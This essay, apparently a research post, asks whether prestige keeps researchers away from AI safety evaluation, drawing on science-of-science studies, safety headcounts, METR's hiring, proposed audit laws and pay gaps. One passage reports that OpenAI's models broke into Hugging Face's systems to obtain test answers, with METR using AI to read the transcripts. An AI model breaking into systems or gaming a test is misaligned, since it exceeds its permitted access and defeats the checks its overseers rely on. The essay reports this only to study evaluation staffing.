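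This supports the idea that researchers go where the recognition is, and suggests how a fashion can sustain itself. Intense competition to hire people who build powerful models could persuade students that this work has a future. But nineteenth-century professors and ministries had little other evidence to judge by, whereas today's researchers can see sales figures and test results. AI companies may be hiring so many people to build models simply because that work makes money.

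The best test of what happens when scientists work on an admired problem comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive with objective quality measures for every structure, including resolution, which is how fine a detail the experiment can distinguish. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting its eventual citations from facts scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

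Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be part of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the range to about the bottom quarter.

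To test whether promising proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein used a comparison group of federally funded scientists whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures and make later discoveries easier. Only about 20% of this group's structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, so its members have much less reason to race. The quality of their structures fell less steeply with a protein's potential than the quality of other scientists' structures did, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they varied how competitive a described project seemed. Researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on the more competitive projects.

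Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run an entirely new experiment to do it. Assuming a cost of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this later work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Other assumptions give a wider range.

The result fits the first step of the claim, because scientists competed harder for the problems that promised more recognition. But the harm was mostly to routine checking within those problems, and the study doesn't show that less prestigious proteins lacked people. Of these findings, this one may apply best to AI companies, which race to release models and can skimp on tests when a rival is close. They race for customers as well as credit, so giving testers equal recognition wouldn't necessarily slow them down. The comparison group is also relevant to evaluation work, because it shows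 that an employer can get people to do systematic, unglamorous work when their jobs don't depend on publishing first.

Teams that lose a race to publish lose less than the simplest models assume. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. In the race for the cave symbols, Carol stayed out because only the winner got any credit. If the losers could finish their work and still collect 79% of the prize, she would enter. Famous problems may therefore attract even more people than the winner-take-all model predicts.

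### The price of a new topic

If researchers crowd into some topics and neglect others, a funder could try to pay them to switch. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money that would take, using NIH calls for proposals on particular subjects. The NIH set money aside for each call, and scientists could either respond or propose a project of their own choice through the ordinary channel. Staff told Myers that they used such calls for subjects where the agency had no active grants, so the calls are a fair parallel to a new fund for neglected evaluation work.

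Myers measured how similar the text of each funding call was to a scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how that similarity and the money on offer affected the decision to apply. Myers also accounted for competition, because a larger budget attracts more rivals, which makes it less attractive to each applicant. Ignoring this effect would understate scientists' interest in money.

Scientists were still far more responsive to how similar a funding call was to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding would shift a scientist's topic by only about 1%. According to an earlier abstract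 of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's topic by one standard deviation would take four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

Most outsiders would still see the same kind of work after a move of one standard deviation. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The team's most natural next project might be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A trial of a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, is one standard deviation further away.

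The fourfold figure combines several reasons scientists stay with their topics. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and specialized knowledge takes years to build. Scientists also have preferences about their work, some of which may concern prestige. We therefore can't tell from the figure how many would move if a neglected topic became more admired and nothing else changed.

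High switching costs would make it hard to draw established capability researchers into AI safety evaluation, whether with money or praise, but they would also make experienced testers less likely to leave whenever another topic became fashionable. Myers found that the targeted grants led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones and that scientists' changes of direction persisted, so a funder might need to pay the extra cost only once.

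Switching research topics is probably easier in AI than in biomedicine. People who train language models and people who test them use much the same software and computers, and neither group has to breed laboratory animals. MATS's programs include working professionals, so people do move into safety research mid-career, though it isn't clear how many of them came from capability teams. Companies can also reassign employees on full pay, as DeepMind and Anthropic did with their interpretability researchers. An employee who moves this way risks less than a professor who has to win a grant in an unfamiliar field.

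Martialay, in *Advancing the Science of Science*, describes an analysis in which few scientists left their original focus, and those who did moved gradually. In Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*, one researcher said that changing direction could lead to greater success, although the scientist behind the analysis said that future studies could look at changes that failed. People whose new topic went badly may have stopped publishing, in which case a study of publications would make switching look safer than it is.

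If established researchers rarely move far from their current topics, the first few years of a career largely determine who is available for evaluation work a decade later. Recruiting a student into evaluation should be much easier than moving a senior researcher there, since the student has no laboratory to re-equip and no reputation to rebuild. But the student needs a post and someone to learn from when choosing a field. A fellow who finishes a placement in evaluation and then can find work only on a capability team may be hard to win back.

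## Where safety and evaluation teams lack people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. About 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same writer's 2022 estimates were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

The writer listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organizations and checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and output, but the final number for each was "an intuitive guess". A doubling of technical staff is plausible because it means growth of 26% a year, close to the writer's long-run trend of 21%. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff would mean growth of 71% a year, far above the writer's trend of about 30%, so much of it probably comes from a more thorough search.

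Even that search missed people. Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* named organizations its search had not found. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also counts only lab teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, which presumably excludes many engineers who build safeguards into products. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, where the post had 30. Another noticed that the figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true number today might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. That correction is probably too large, because part of the rise in past figures came from a changed assumption about how organizations grow.

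Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. If technical staff kept growing by 21% a year, there would now be about 730. The 2025 figures for some of the main employers were:

| Employer | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| METR | 31 | not listed |
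| Apollo Research | 19 | not listed |
| European AI Office | not listed | 50 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | not listed | 10 |

The writer classed three of these employers (METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute) as evaluation organizations. Together they had 100 technical staff, about a sixth of the total. Organizations classed under interpretability had 122, including all 40 people at Anthropic, because each organization got a single label. Groups still active in agent foundations, one of Braun's examples of ambitious work, had eight people in total. By headcount, theory looks far more neglected than evaluation, which fits Wentworth's view better than the view that grand problems are taking all the people. But a headcount doesn't show how many people each kind of work needs, or how many more its employers would hire if they could.

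### METR has money and wants more people

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, says a shortage of people, not money, limits its growth. Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times its size and could raise the funds for that, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the article from August. METR had 35 staff at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited which questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally, and wanted the whole field to be ten times larger.

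METR's finances support the claim about money. METR announced in its *Updates* on August 14 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If an employee costs $600,000 a year with overheads, a figure invented for illustration, that would pay for about 118 person-years of work, or the whole staff for more than three years.

The part about people is harder to reconcile with what METR had told its supporters two months earlier. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" for its successful hiring. METR had hired researchers from top doctoral programs, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit, and had moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. Both statements are probably a little slanted, since progress reports tend to emphasize good news and an interview about a shortage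 can attract applicants. Both could also be true, because METR could have plenty of good candidates for a few posts but far too few to staff an organization several times as large.

In a 2024 recruitment post, METR was already calling researchers and engineers with substantial machine-learning research experience "the main bottleneck" to its work on whether AI systems could automate AI research. METR has since become much better known, but its staff hasn't grown much, from 31 in the 2025 count to 35. The two figures come from different methods, so the true change may be somewhat larger or smaller.

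METR's advertisements give a better idea of whom it can't easily find:

- METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a general research post, offered $285,548 to $503,116. It went up on March 10 and was still listed on June 12.
- METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000 to someone who could set a team's research agenda and had experience of hiring and developing researchers.
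- A cyberforensics post offered $402,048 to $578,583 in September, as the security blogger Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, noted with some scorn.

A post that stays open for three months hasn't necessarily gone unfilled, because an employer can hire several people through one advertisement. Counting advertisements can also understate a shortage. The 80,000 Hours job board page *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists four open roles at METR, very few for an organization that wants to multiply in size, presumably because METR doesn't advertise posts it has no hope of filling.

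The forensics job grew out of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes what the agents left behind: about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. No small team could read all that, so METR's investigators gave most of the reading to AI systems. They used about $400,000 in computing credits and had to ask OpenAI to raise their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

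So AI can replace some evaluators, or at least those who would have read transcripts. But the investigators then had to work out whether the AI's account of the evidence was true, which takes considerable experience. Employers in Teichman's interviews had the same problem with juniors who accept bad code from an AI system. If the same happens in testing, evaluation teams will need fewer people for routine work but will be just as short of people who can check the AI's work.

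METR has also had trouble with routine upkeep. Attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and, by Ottenheimer's account, ran up roughly $600,000 in charges over three weeks before anyone noticed. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. Monitoring bills and securing access keys is unglamorous work, and an organization with 35 people and many requests for help can easily neglect it. We don't know whether METR had tried and failed to hire someone for it.

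### Audits that new laws would require

Until recently, frontier labs chose whether and when to bring in outside evaluators. Some American states have begun to require outside checks, and lawmakers in Congress want to do the same. Irwin (2026) reported on November 13 in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to carry out the stricter proposals.

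| Measure | What outsiders would do | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Check whether companies keep their own safety promises | Passed in July |
| Mass Wins Act, Massachusetts | Audit compliance every year and assess models for catastrophic risk about every four months | Before the state legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Audit how companies monitor and reduce risk, and for the largest developers judge whether that is good enough | Unlikely to pass in this Congress |

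California's SB 813 would have the state certify independent verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

How many auditors this takes depends mostly on how deep the audits go. Suppose that the Massachusetts rule covered five companies. An assessment every four months would keep a team at each company busy more or less all year. Six METR staff are due to get access to Anthropic much like that of its own employees, and with teams of that size the rule would need

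5 × 6 = 30 people

which is nearly all of METR. With teams of 20 it would need 100, as many as METR, Apollo Research and the technical side of the UK institute had between them in 2025. The yearly compliance audits would come on top. These are small numbers by the standards of accounting, and they could still use up the entire supply of experienced people.

The experts Irwin quotes agree that it will be difficult. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people can answer both technical questions and questions about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser of AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. Both have some stake in this, since Frazier teaches some of the skills auditors need and AVERI designs audit standards.

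Independence rules would shrink the pool further. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, has called for evaluators that are "meaningfully independent" of the companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the same people appear at several of its members. For example, one METR board member had been a founding advisor to Transluce. The head of another group, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees were held to the independence standards of financial auditors, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

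Both critics are hostile to the present arrangements, but they describe a real difficulty. Much of what an auditor needs to know about frontier models is easiest to learn at a frontier lab, and former employees still have friends there and perhaps own shares in it. A state that required auditors to have no such ties would get more independent auditors, but probably less skilled ones, at least for the first few years.

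Prestige can't explain much of this shortage. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says that the Illinois statute describes a profession that doesn't exist. If so, researchers haven't had the chance to avoid it. Prestige may matter more from now on, as students decide whether to train for it. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill under which, Jacobs told Irwin, the government would do some of the checking itself until there are enough independent auditors.

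### Government institutes

It isn't obvious who in the US government would do that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US standards agency that tests AI models, had about ten people in the 2025 count. The European AI Office had 50 and the UK AI Security Institute had 75. The UK figure may be low, because The Cognitive Revolution later reported that the institute had roughly 100 technical experts.

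Staff totals like these don't show how many jobs are unfilled. The American center might want fifty more people, or it might have no vacancies because nobody has approved an eleventh post. In the second case, it would still have too few people for the work the public needs, but making evaluation more admired wouldn't add any. Government bodies may also have to turn away able applicants over citizenship or security clearance, as Zurek found.

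Government bodies draw on the same small group of specialists as everyone else. METR gives the European AI Office technical assistance and partners with the UK institute. The AI Office may be unable to recruit such specialists itself, or it may just find it cheaper to use METR's for a few weeks than to employ its own. Either way, helping the AI Office leaves METR less time to test models in California. Many of the people Irwin covers doubt that a federal agency could evaluate AI fast enough in any case, and expect politics to interfere with its staffing and funding.

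### Hiring at the labs

Safety researchers at the four labs in the 2025 count came to 90, and several readers thought that too low. One of them compared the post's growth rate with figures for capability researchers and concluded that their number was rising by 30% to 40% a year. If capability staff grow by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the number of safety researchers for each capability researcher falls by about a tenth every year:

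1.21 / 1.35 ≈ 0.90

Safety would then become a smaller part of the field even as safety teams grew. This is consistent with researchers preferring prestigious problems, but at least as consistent with companies creating more capability jobs because those jobs bring in revenue. A lab decides how many safety researchers to employ before any applicant can express a preference.

The labs also want many people for security, judging by the analysis Zurek cites, but it covers only one job board, so we can't use it to work out security's share of all lab hiring. Stepmark's *August 7th Newsletter*, citing Business Insider, reports that in August 2026 Nvidia was also recruiting a founding technical leader, security researchers, evaluators and managers for a team that would test AI agents before release. Evaluation organizations therefore have to compete with one of the richest companies in the world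 for experienced staff to do the same kind of work.

The broadest evidence on where AI specialists go comes from *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The study counts a move as a flow of AI talent if the title or description of the job the person was leaving contains an AI-related term.

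The tenth of firms that hired the most AI talent took in 55.8% of it in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. In the United States, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple held the most central positions. But throughout the period, the top tenth of firms hired about 83% of workers leaving other kinds of jobs, so AI hiring had been unusually dispersed and was becoming more like the rest of the labor market.

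Li and colleagues also estimated how far past hiring helps a firm to hire more. An exponent of 1 would mean that a firm that had taken in twice as much AI talent goes on to attract twice as many new people. They found 1.046 in the United States, and

2^1.046 ≈ 2.06

so the advantage of size is only slightly more than proportional there. In Southeast Asia the exponent was 1.239, which gives 2.36. For other jobs it was a little below 1 in all three markets. Leading positions also changed hands quite often. In an average year 72.6% of the most central American firms in AI kept their place, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs.

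Li and colleagues note that a firm's hiring advantage may come from its earlier hires, from lasting differences in how attractive firms are, or from its capacity to hire. Prestige would be part of attractiveness, but so would pay, and the data can't separate the two. The data also don't distinguish safety work from capability work, so a researcher who left an AI job at a bank for Alphabet's safety team counts the same as one who went there to build a larger model. The records stop in 2022, before most of the growth in frontier labs and before METR was an independent organization. They make it plausible that a few employers attract a growing share of AI specialists, but they don't show that this leaves safety work short of people.

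### Many applicants, few senior candidates

Training programs turn away most applicants, while METR can't find enough staff at $500,000 a year. The applicants are mostly not the people METR needs. They apply for fellowships and junior posts, while the hardest jobs to fill require someone who can already run a team or has a specialty, such as digital forensics, that hardly anyone in AI safety has learned. In an older advertisement for someone to lead its work on building test suites, METR suggested that former founders and chief technology officers might suit the job.

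The division has exceptions. Some of METR's recent hires came straight from doctoral programs and weren't senior. Like the contractors METR promoted, they may have been people whose ability METR could assess. It had watched the contractors work, and it usually puts applicants through some combination of code screens, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial, as METR's *Careers* explains. An applicant with neither a strong record nor a place in the right network has to do well in those first, and some people who could do the job surely won't do well in them.

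METR has also looked beyond the usual candidates. It used 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a page for the audience of a popular mathematics channel, to challenge readers to make a program for AI chips run faster, or to cheat without an AI reviewer catching them. This may attract people who had never considered a career in evaluation, but probably few with ten years' experience managing researchers.

The prestige view predicts that designers of new tests are easier to hire than people to do maintenance, and job openings allow a rough check on this. METR's hiring looks more like the reverse. METR found infrastructure engineers good enough to promote, yet it is advertising for people to set research agendas, one of the most prestigious jobs an evaluation organization can offer. The forensics post and the unnoticed theft support the prestige view, and all this evidence comes from one employer. Still, it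 is hard to see how a distaste for routine work would leave the leadership posts empty.

Vacancies reveal very little about why people don't apply. The research post that METR advertised in March was an on-site job in Berkeley, and a copy on a job board limited it to applicants in the United States. Someone who didn't apply may have wanted to stay in London, preferred building models, held shares in a lab that they would lose by leaving, or never seen the advertisement. Filling a post doesn't necessarily reduce the overall shortage, because a safety researcher who moves from a lab to an evaluator, as Benton (2026) describes doing in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, leaves a vacancy at the lab.

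METR pays salaries close to those at the companies but can't offer shares. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks more company staff might join anyway once there is a clear system of regulation, according to 金融界. A law like the one in Massachusetts would give evaluators an official role without changing METR's pay. If experienced people then left capability teams to become auditors, that would be better evidence for the prestige view than unfilled posts are, although the law would also make the jobs more secure and give auditors some power over the companies.

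## What researchers trade for pay, recognition and independence

Job offers are better evidence of people's motives than vacancies are. Someone who accepts $60,000 from an employer that allows publishing, and turns down $70,000 from one that forbids it, gives up $10,000 a year. An economist who can see both offers knows how much the person gave up, though not necessarily why.

### Several offers to one biologist

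For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) asked biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral position about the job offers they had received. The main sample had 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had more than one, according to *Scientific workforce*, a lecture on the study (Williams, 2015). For each offer, Stern asked whether the employer would let the biologist publish, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the biologist could continue earlier research there.

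It matters that the offers went to the same person. Take two invented biologists with three offers each:

| | Publishing allowed | Publishing forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $120,000 and $120,000 | $140,000 |
| Ben | $60,000 | $70,000 and $70,000 |
| Average of the offers | $100,000 | about $93,300 |

Both Ana and Ben would earn a seventh less in a job with freedom to publish. Pooling their six offers makes such jobs appear to pay better, because Ana is in greater demand and more of her offers come from employers that allow publishing. Stern's data showed much the same pattern. The link between science and low pay appeared only when he compared each person's offers with one another, and it held when he left out academic jobs. Economists usually quote the discount as roughly a quarter of salary.

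The discount probably understates what the biologists would give up, because a firm may also benefit from letting its scientists publish. Suppose publishing is worth $30,000 a year to Ana and makes her $20,000 more productive, and her employer passes half of that gain on to her. The gap between her offers is then

30,000 − 0.5 × 20,000 = $20,000

although she would have accepted a cut of $30,000.

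Stern studied 66 biologists more than two decades ago, which is a small basis for conclusions about AI. He also had to assume that employers who allowed publishing didn't differ in other ways that affect pay, and that all the offers were equally serious. But his method fits the question well, and his results suggest that many scientists weigh other things against money.

Being able to publish brings a biologist recognition, but it also lets them follow interesting questions, help other scientists and stay employable elsewhere. *The Price of Silence* separated some of these motives by studying how much extra pay scientists would need to accept an otherwise identical job that didn't let them publish. Those who valued publications mainly as a way to get jobs needed less extra pay than those who valued them as a way to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists needed more.

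This counts against the prestige view. If young researchers want papers mostly because papers lead to jobs, an employer can compensate them for not publishing with fairly little extra pay. An evaluator that must keep its results secret will have to pay the most to hire able people who want to contribute to public knowledge, and some of them may be the people it wants.

Scientists may also want control over what they work on. Williams describes a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which a company can assign its scientists to projects, while a university lets them choose. The company therefore has to pay extra:

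extra pay = (1 − a) × z

Here a is the chance that the scientist would have chosen the assigned project anyway, and z is the extra pay needed to make up for an unwanted one. Suppose a tester would need an extra $50,000 to make up for a full year of unwanted work. If the tester would have chosen 70% of the assigned work anyway, the employer has to add $15,000, and if 90%, only $5,000. Unglamorous work needn't cost much extra if the employer can find people who like it.

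### Which doctoral students prefer industry

People differ a good deal in these preferences and choose jobs to match. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about independence, publishing, peer recognition and interest in basic research. Students who preferred a job in industry cared less about these things than students who preferred academia, and more about salary, access to resources and applied work.

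The study measured students' career preferences, not the jobs they took. It also grouped recognition with independence and curiosity, so a student with a weak "taste for science" may still want admiration, perhaps from colleagues at a famous company. Frontier labs don't fit the old division well either, because students who want money and students who want prestige could end up at the same lab.

These preferences can change quickly. In a later study by Roach and Sauermann of 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities, 80% found an academic research career attractive in 2010. According to BioTechniques' *The real reasons PhDs are leaving academia*, only 55% were still interested three years later, while another 5% had become interested. Students were told to disregard the job market when answering, so a shortage of professorships can't directly explain the fall. If doctoral training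 can change what people want that much in three years, a good or bad placement in evaluation might change it too.

### Approving of safety work and doing it

Most AI researchers say safety research should get more priority. About 70% said so in a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences, as did about two-thirds in a survey published in 2021. Both surveys predate the AI agents and incidents that now dominate the debate.

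Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share doesn't apply to AI researchers in general, because the 25 came from 182 people invited, and the team had looked partly for people who had written about self-improving AI. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four others had done so before. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the labs.

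In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to pace automated AI development. A copy of the list from July 28 has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Divided by each company's technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount, that gives

Anthropic: 533 / 40 ≈ 13 signatories for each safety researcher
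OpenAI: 330 / 15 = 22

The headcount was a year old and probably too low, and some signatories work in policy or security. Even if there were three times as many safety staff as the headcount shows, most signatories at these two companies would be doing other work. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, who direct some of that other work.

Employees who sign but stay in their jobs aren't necessarily hypocrites. Signing takes very little, while moving to a safety team may mean learning a new specialty and competing for one of a few posts. Someone who designs data centers may be right to think that other people would make better testers. A rule that slows every company down also differs from one engineer's decision to leave, which would barely affect the engineer's own company. Benton writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped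 in a race, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

The gap between approving of safety work and doing it also tells us little about prestige. About 70% of researchers could sincerely want safety to have more priority and still all prefer that somebody else did the work. To find out whether recognition keeps the signatories where they are, a survey would need a question something like "Would you move to a testing team at your present pay, and if not, what would have to change?" Even then, the answers wouldn't commit anyone to moving.

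### Salary and shares

METR nearly matches the labs on salary, so the pay gap comes mostly from shares. Government salaries are far lower. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000.

The lab's figures in this example are invented. The lab pays $450,000 a year and grants new employees shares worth $1.6 million, a quarter of which become theirs after each year of work. The evaluator pays the same salary, and the government institute pays $190,000 (about £145,000).

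| Employer | Salary | Shares per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $450,000 | $400,000 | $850,000 |
| Independent evaluator | $450,000 | none | $450,000 |
| Government institute | $190,000 | none | $190,000 |

The yearly gaps, before tax, are

lab and evaluator: 850,000 − 450,000 = $400,000
lab and government institute: 850,000 − 190,000 = $660,000

The researcher would give up 47% of the lab's package to join the evaluator and 78% to join the government. The biologists in Stern's study gave up about a quarter of their salary for freedom to publish, so on these numbers, someone with similar tastes would stay at the lab even if evaluation were as prestigious as building models. A lower share price would narrow the pay gap, and employees of a private company can't always sell their shares when they want to.

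The date when an employee's shares vest, or become their property, also matters. In the example, a researcher who left after ten months would lose the first $400,000, which they would have kept by working two more months. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the shares gave him some credibility. An auditor who owns no shares in a lab has the same advantage, but meeting that requirement would be expensive for people who have just left one.

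Shares may also make it easier to leave later. A researcher whose shares have vested, and who has sold some, can afford to take a lower salary than a recent graduate can. Experienced researchers might therefore move from labs to evaluators after a few years, if they still want to leave by then.

Contracts as well as pay can keep researchers in their jobs. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that companies were trying to keep elite researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, which stop people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. A researcher bound by such an agreement may stay without preferring the work to the alternatives.

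### People who changed employers

METR hired several people from frontier labs in 2026, and at least two of them explained why they moved. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety and that nobody outside can see what the companies are doing. He writes that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible and so give companies more reason to deal with the risks.

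Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR at about the same time. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he had enjoyed working there and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the move surprised some of his friends and family. He said he moved because the stakes were so high. METR has also recruited Rif Saurous from Google.

These moves seem to be weak evidence against the prestige view, even though all three researchers left famous companies for a small nonprofit. Benton and Engels already did safety work, so neither left capability work. Engels wants to study where misalignment comes from during training and whether existing safeguards are good enough, which are some of the most admired questions in the field, and he doesn't plan to spend his time on upkeep. METR may also be quite prestigious among the people whose opinion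 he cares about.

Bilal Chughtai is a better example of someone who turned to less admired work. When he left DeepMind's safety team in September, he said he would focus in his next role on helping more people work effectively on catastrophic risks from AI. That sounds like the training and organizing that Kidd thinks the field undervalues.

One researcher left METR for OpenAI in 2026, after about 1.7 years, to measure and model recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The researcher expected to learn more from inside the company about how close it was. They said that money was not the largest factor, and that the average research engineer who wanted to do good should still choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic. They planned to quit or change teams if they could not publish anything meaningful within four to six months.

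Several people who knew the field reacted badly to the move. One, apparently a friend, suspected that the researcher mainly wanted importance and attention, with money perhaps second. Another warned that if METR becomes a good route into the labs, its staff will have a reason to write reports that the labs like. Some thought the work would mostly help OpenAI speed up, which would mean the researcher had switched from evaluation to capability work even though the job description hadn't changed. The researcher disagreed. Anyone classifying such moves as "safety" or "capability" for a study would have to settle that disagreement first.

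The desire to publish can also lead researchers to change labs. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI systems fail, announced in Carlini (2025), *Career Update*, that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to continue his research at Anthropic. Willison (2025), in *5th March 2025*, attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration at how hard it had become to publish at DeepMind. Stern's biologists also valued being able to publish. But Carlini was already well known and both employers were famous, so he didn't have to give up prestige to move.

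Some people leave because of what their employer does. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (turntrout) objects to a deal that Google signed with the military, so equal recognition for safety work wouldn't have kept Turner there. Company leaders had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner spent months testing whether anyone powerful would refuse.

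An employer's conduct can also attract people. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had gained the most from researchers' worries about safety at other companies, and that engineers might avoid companies they considered reckless for fear of sharing the blame. A reputation for caution had become a kind of prestige, and it drew people to a company that also builds some of the most powerful models.

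### Why their reasons are weak evidence

Researchers who publicly explain their career choices are an unrepresentative group. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios. Someone who moves from a safety team to a capability team for a better manager and a shorter commute won't normally write a post about it, and reporters won't ask. People who considered joining METR but stayed at Google don't appear in the public record. We can use a handful of well-known cases to show that a motive exists, but not to estimate how common it is.

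Researchers' explanations for leaving a lab also leave things out. When Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he published a letter warning that "the world is in peril." CNN (2026) noted that the letter didn't say why he was leaving. Yao (not the Yao who compared citation counts) moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in September 2025, and in *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) put 60% of the reasons in a category that was mostly confidential. Yao also wanted experience of more than one lab, and remarked that people who do core research no longer write papers.

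If Yao is right about papers, some capability researchers already accept the lack of public credit that supposedly puts people off testing. They may get recognition from colleagues instead, or be paid enough not to mind.

People can also give an honest reason for leaving a job that doesn't explain which job they take next. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a startup she had cofounded, in the summer of 2026. She said the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused position. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that she was to rejoin OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed considered that subject especially dangerous. Her stated reasons explain why she would stop running a company, but not why she would choose that subject over testing or anything else.

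### What declined offers could reveal

Stern's method would work for AI safety if somebody collected researchers' job offers. Engels is one of the few people whose rejected offers are public, but the salaries, shares and work that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed are not public. A useful record would include these details for each offer, along with the city, the freedom to publish and the likely supervisor's name.

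The most informative evidence would come from researchers choosing between two offers from the same lab, one on its capability team and one on its testing team, with the same pay, shares and office. If most chose the capability team, money couldn't be the reason. They might still choose it because its problems are more interesting, rather than for recognition, so the evidence would also need to include choices between testing jobs that differ mainly in recognition, such as whether the tester's name appears on the published results.

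Even simple counts of why candidates decline offers would help. Suppose an evaluator made 50 offers and candidates declined 20. If 12 of the 20 joined safety teams at frontier labs, five joined capability teams and three didn't want to move to Berkeley, the appeal of capability work could explain at most five refusals, and the labs' higher pay might account for several of those. If 15 had joined capability teams for no more money, the view that prestige draws researchers away would look much stronger.

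The employer would have to find out where candidates who declined went instead, because people tend to give polite reasons for saying no. It would also miss anyone who never applied. To reach them, it would have to make definite offers to researchers on capability teams and record their responses.

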